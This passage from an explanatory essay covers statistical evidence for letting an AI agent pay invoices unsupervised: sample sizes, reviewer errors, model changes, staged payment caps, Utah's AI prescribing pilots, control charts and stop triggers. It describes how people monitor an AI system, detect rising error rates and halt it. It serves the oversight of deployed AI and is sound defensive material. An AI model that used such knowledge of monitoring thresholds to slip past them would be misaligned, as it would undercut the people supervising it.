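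A firm can reduce the problem by testing a few invoices from each of many suppliers. With five per supplier, the factor falls to 1.4 and the test needs about 8,400 payments. The firm cannot estimate the correlation from an error-free test, because there are no errors to compare. It can estimate the correlation from the errors its fixed checks block, which are far more common, although errors that get past the checks may cluster differently.

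Mistakes by the oracle, the procedure that judges each payment, can do more damage than correlation. Suppose an agent gets 0.1% of 10,000 payments wrong, and the staff who check them wrongly flag 1% of the correct ones. They will report about 110 errors, of which only ten are real. If the true error rate doubled to 0.2%, the reported rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2%. No agent could pass a test of 5,990 payments at that false alarm rate. A second person can solve this by reviewing the 110 flagged payments, which takes less than a day.

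Missed errors are harder to deal with, since nobody rechecks a payment that seems correct. If staff catch only 70% of errors and find none in a test of 5,990 payments, the test shows a true rate below about 0.07%, not 0.05%. The firm would need to test about 8,600 payments to show a rate below 0.05%. It can measure the miss rate by planting known errors among the payments that staff check. Comparing two reviewers is a weaker test. Zhao points out that agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share, as when both rely on the same incorrect supplier list.

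### Changes that make the evidence out of date

Even a perfect test applies only to the mix of invoices it covered. Suppose that, after all checks, an agent gets 0.02% of invoices from established suppliers wrong and 0.4% of first invoices from new suppliers. If the company expands into a new region and first invoices from new suppliers rise from 5% to 15% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 0.039%, which is within the limit, to 0.077%.

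The agent can change as well. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart. Pan and colleagues treat a change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow as a reason to retest every part it affects, because results from the old configuration may no longer apply. This is a serious problem for the café chain, whose test takes six months. The sample specification also expires after six months, so the chain's evidence would expire just as the test finished.

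Replaying old invoices can shorten the test. If the chain keeps 6,000 past invoices with their correct payments, it can run a new version of the agent on all of them in a day or so without sending any money. This would test the model and the fixed checks, but not the reviewers or the suppliers' current payment portals. The stored invoices become less useful each time developers adjust the prompts to fix errors on them, so the chain should withhold some of them from the developers.

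The error rate does not cover deliberate attacks, because criminals adapt to the firm's defences. A firm can pay specialists to look for weaknesses to fix, but their findings will not give the probability that an attack succeeds.

### The classic case against testing for very rare failures

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing cannot support very low failure rates in software. In one, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could run a test long enough to show that an aircraft system fails only about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, the test would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected building several versions of the software and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the versions fail independently,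 and experiments had found that separately written programs sometimes fail on the same inputs. Showing that the versions were independent enough would take as much testing as the original claim.

Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an assessor knows only that a system has run for a certain time without failing, the system has only about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, after an agent makes 6,000 correct payments, the chance that its next 6,000 will all be correct is about one half. Much greater confidence would have to come from evidence other than the test, such as knowledge of how the system was built. They doubted that such knowledge could ever justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

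Most payment limits are far less demanding than that, so the argument does not rule out testing an agent against a limit of 0.05%. The argument is a strong objection to testing for the rare shared faults that can cost a firm the most. A company would need about 15 years of operation without such a fault to show that its agent would send a month of payments to the wrong account less than once in five years. The specification's cap on payments to new accounts does not depend on knowing how often the fault occurs, which is a good reason to rely on the cap instead of testing.

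### Prior evidence, weighted samples and forecasts

One reply to the 1993 papers is that a firm usually knows something about an agent before testing it. Suppose the firm believes that an agent is either good, with an error rate of 0.01%, or poor, with a rate of 0.1%. If it considers the two equally likely, it needs about 3,270 error-free payments to become 95% sure that the agent is good. If it already considers a good agent four times as likely as a poor one, it needs about 1,730. The smaller number is justified if the initial belief comes from the same agent's record on similar invoices at another company, but not if it comes from the vendor's sales presentation. The calculation also assumes that the agent's error rate must be one of these two values.

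A firm can also test risky cases more often than they occur and then give them less weight in the result. Suppose first invoices from new suppliers make up 5% of payments but account for 90% of errors, and the overall error rate is 0.05%. A random sample of 10,000 payments would contain about five errors, too few for a precise estimate. If the firm instead tests 5,000 new-supplier invoices and 5,000 other payments, it would expect about 45 errors. It would then count each new-supplier error as 0.1, because those invoices are ten times as common in the test as in use, and each other error as 1.9. The estimate would be about as precise as one from 36,000 random payments.

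This method is much less useful when the test finds no errors. If all 10,000 of those payments were correct, the 5,000 routine ones would show only that the routine error rate was below 0.06%. Since routine invoices are 95% of the total, the overall rate could still be 0.057%, which is above the limit. A random sample of 5,990 payments without an error would have been enough to show that the agent met the limit. Weighting therefore helps most when the firm expects to find errors or has other evidence that routine payments are safe. It also cannot correct for cases that the test leaves out. Zhao recommends checking for missing cases and for results that depend on a few heavily weighted cases.

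Recent research tries to estimate the probability of language model failures that are too rare to observe directly. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied small models and outputs that random testing would almost never produce. The most accurate method searched for inputs that made the output more likely, then corrected for having chosen those inputs. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely a model was to give a harmful response to each question in a set, then used the pattern among the highest probabilities to forecast the worst case in a set up to 1,000 times larger.

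A firm could try something similar by running an agent many times on each stored invoice and recording how often it chose the wrong supplier. An invoice that goes wrong once in 50 attempts would usually pass a single test, but the error suggests that similar invoices could go wrong too. Such forecasts assume that future invoices resemble the tested ones, so they would not account for a new portal design that misled the agent every time. They are a good way to find weak spots, but a firm should not yet use them instead of counting real errors.

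### Raising the payment cap as evidence accumulates

A firm can let the agent make small payments alone after a short test and larger ones after a longer test. If the agent has made n payments without an error, its error rate is probably below 3/n, which gives a cautious cap:

largest payment = acceptable monthly loss ÷ (payments per month × 3/n)

Suppose the company with 10,000 invoices a month will risk one month's saving, $30,000. The formula then gives a cap of n dollars, so after 3,000 error-free payments the agent can pay invoices of up to $3,000 on its own. The café chain would get the same cap, because its saving and its number of payments are both ten times smaller, but it would take ten times as long to raise it. The formula assumes that every error loses the whole payment, which overstates the loss from duplicate payments that suppliers refund.

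| Error-free payments so far | Largest payment without approval | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | None | A person approves every payment |
| 300 | $300 | Staff check every payment the next day |
| 3,000 | $3,000 | Staff check every payment within a week |
| 6,000 | $6,000 | Staff check a random sample |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | Staff check a random sample |

In the first stage, a payment should count as an error if the person approving it had to correct it, because that person will not be there in the next stage. The firm also needs evidence from large invoices before it raises the cap, because they may have more lines and part deliveries than small ones. It can get this evidence by having the agent draft large payments while people still approve them, and scoring the drafts.

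An agent that makes one error does not have to start over. If it makes one error in 6,000 payments, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.079% instead of the 0.05% it would be with no errors, and the cap falls from $6,000 to about $3,800. However, each review of the cap gives a poor agent another chance to pass by luck, so a firm that reviews the cap every week should require stronger evidence each time than one that reviews it twice a year.

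### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah is already using staged release for medical prescribing, which matters more than paying most invoices. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments. An approved payee list restricts a payment agent in a similar way.

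Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which goes up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterward. After that, physicians review only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that the sample is weekly. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), quoting the company, reports that it is 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. To advance, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

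These numbers are too small to show that the error rate is low. If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be almost 3%. If none of the first 500 does, it could still be 0.6%. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, they could still disagree with as many as 10% in the long run. They would have to agree with at least 99 of the 100 to show with 95% confidence that the agreement rate exceeds 95%.

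The later sample will not find rare errors quickly either. If the system treats 1,000 patients a month and makes a mistake with 0.5% of them, a 10% sample of that month's patients has about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes. The stages are more useful for catching a clearly bad system. One that harmed 5% of patients would have about a 0.6% chance of getting through the first 100 without a serious event.

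That may be enough for acne cream, since most mistakes cause little harm and the patient can stop using it. A finance department could reasonably use the same numbers for small payments to established suppliers, but not for irreversible transfers, because reviewing those afterward can reveal a mistake but can't recover the money.

Utah's other pilots have larger stages. Legion Health's system renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests, which physicians review in advance, and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which they review afterward. The threshold sensibly rises as supervision decreases. But a system with nine disagreements in 1,000 would meet the second requirement, and its true disagreement rate could be almost 1.6%.

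A third company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) originally set the first stage at 250 patients in total. Most of those patients could have been taking the same few medicines, leaving the system almost untested on the rest. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately after 250 prescriptions, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A firm could count each type of invoice separately too, so that thousands of repeat invoices do not qualify an agent to pay new suppliers.

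A physician can also agree with a wrong prescription, and agreement is weaker evidence when the physician works for the company being tested. Doctronic's first five months of results broadly matched physicians' judgment, but the sample was small and the physicians were Doctronic's own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has begun an independent review. A firm that buys a payment agent should likewise have its own staff or an outside auditor judge the payments, instead of relying on the vendor's error count.

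The most useful part of the Utah approach may be that a system does not advance if it misses a target, however long the pilot has run, and that the state can end the pilot at any time. Many commercial trials instead have a fixed launch date, which puts pressure on staff to explain away bad results. The Utah agreements are also meant to ensure that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases.

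### Control charts for rare errors

After release, the firm needs to notice if the error rate rises. A standard control chart plots the number of errors each month and signals a problem when that number is more than three standard deviations above the average. At 10,000 payments a month and an error rate of 0.05%, the average is five and the chart signals at 12. If the error rate doubled, the chart would take more than three months on average to signal. The café chain would average one error every two months, so its chart would show mostly zeros.

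For rare errors, a running score works better because it can raise an alarm before the end of the month. Quality engineers call this a cumulative sum chart. In a simple version for the 0.05% limit, each error adds 1,000 points and each correct payment subtracts one. The score cannot fall below zero, and it triggers an alarm at 3,000. At one error every 2,000 payments, the points from one error are usually gone before the next, but four errors close together set off the alarm.

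| True error rate | Average payments before an alarm | Time at 10,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (the limit) | About 98,000 | 10 months |
| 0.1% | About 11,000 | 5 weeks |
| 0.2% | About 2,800 | 8 days |

The first row is the false alarm rate for an agent exactly at its limit, and a better agent would have a lower one. At the café chain, an increase in the error rate to 0.2% would take almost three months to detect. A lower alarm threshold would shorten that time but cause more false alarms.

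The score includes only errors that somebody finds. If an agent's error rate is at the limit, staff who check 500 random payments a month will find about one error every four months, which is too few for any chart. The firm therefore has to add errors found through bank returns, supplier complaints and monthly supplier statements. Many of these are reported weeks late, so a sudden fall in the score may mean only that complaints have not come in yet.

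Blocked payments give an earlier warning because there are more of them. In the earlier example, the fixed checks stop 180 errors a month. If those errors were independent, the monthly count would have a standard deviation of about 13, and a rise to 230 would be a clear signal. But errors cluster, so the firm should measure the normal variation before it sets an alert threshold.

This affected one result in a study of self-driving cars. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which test cars from four companies left autonomous mode on California roads. At Waymo, the rate per mile appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but the variance of the monthly counts was about twice what independent events would produce. After allowing for this, Pan and colleagues could no longer distinguish Waymo's improvement from zero, though the improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remained. If the variance of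 the 180 blocked payments were also doubled, their standard deviation would be about 19, and a month with 230 would no longer exceed the usual threshold of three standard deviations.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A chart is useful only if an alarm changes what the agent may do. ISO 2859 has rules for this. If two of five consecutive batches fail, the buyer moves to a stricter plan, and it returns to the normal plan after five batches in a row pass. If five batches fail under the stricter plan, the buyer stops accepting the product until the supplier improves it. A payment agent needs faster rules, because it can make hundreds of payments before a monthly batch is complete:

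| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Any payment to an account outside the approved list | Stop all payments |
| The error score reaches 3,000 | A person approves every payment |
| The checks block 20 payments in a day, when eight is normal | Start no new payments until someone finds the cause |
| The vendor changes the model, or the firm changes the prompts or tools | Replay stored invoices, then return to the $300 cap |
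| Staff miss too many planted errors | Freeze the payment cap until they repeat the checks |

The first trigger needs only one event because the specification bans such payments by design. A single banned payment would mean that the fixed check had failed and that every other payment could be at risk. The last trigger concerns the staff, because if they have stopped catching errors, a clean record no longer supports a higher cap.

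The firm should also decide in advance who may restart the agent and what evidence they need. If a supplier's new invoice layout caused the errors, replaying that supplier's invoices may be enough. If nobody can find the cause, a week without errors is weak evidence unless the agent makes enough payments in that time. An agent with four times the permitted error rate has about a 1% chance of making 2,300 payments without a mistake, so a clean run of that length would be strong evidence that its error rate is lower than that.

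Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses to more severe risks, from extra logging to complete isolation. When the agent must be stopped, ordinary code should stop it immediately and a person should restart it.
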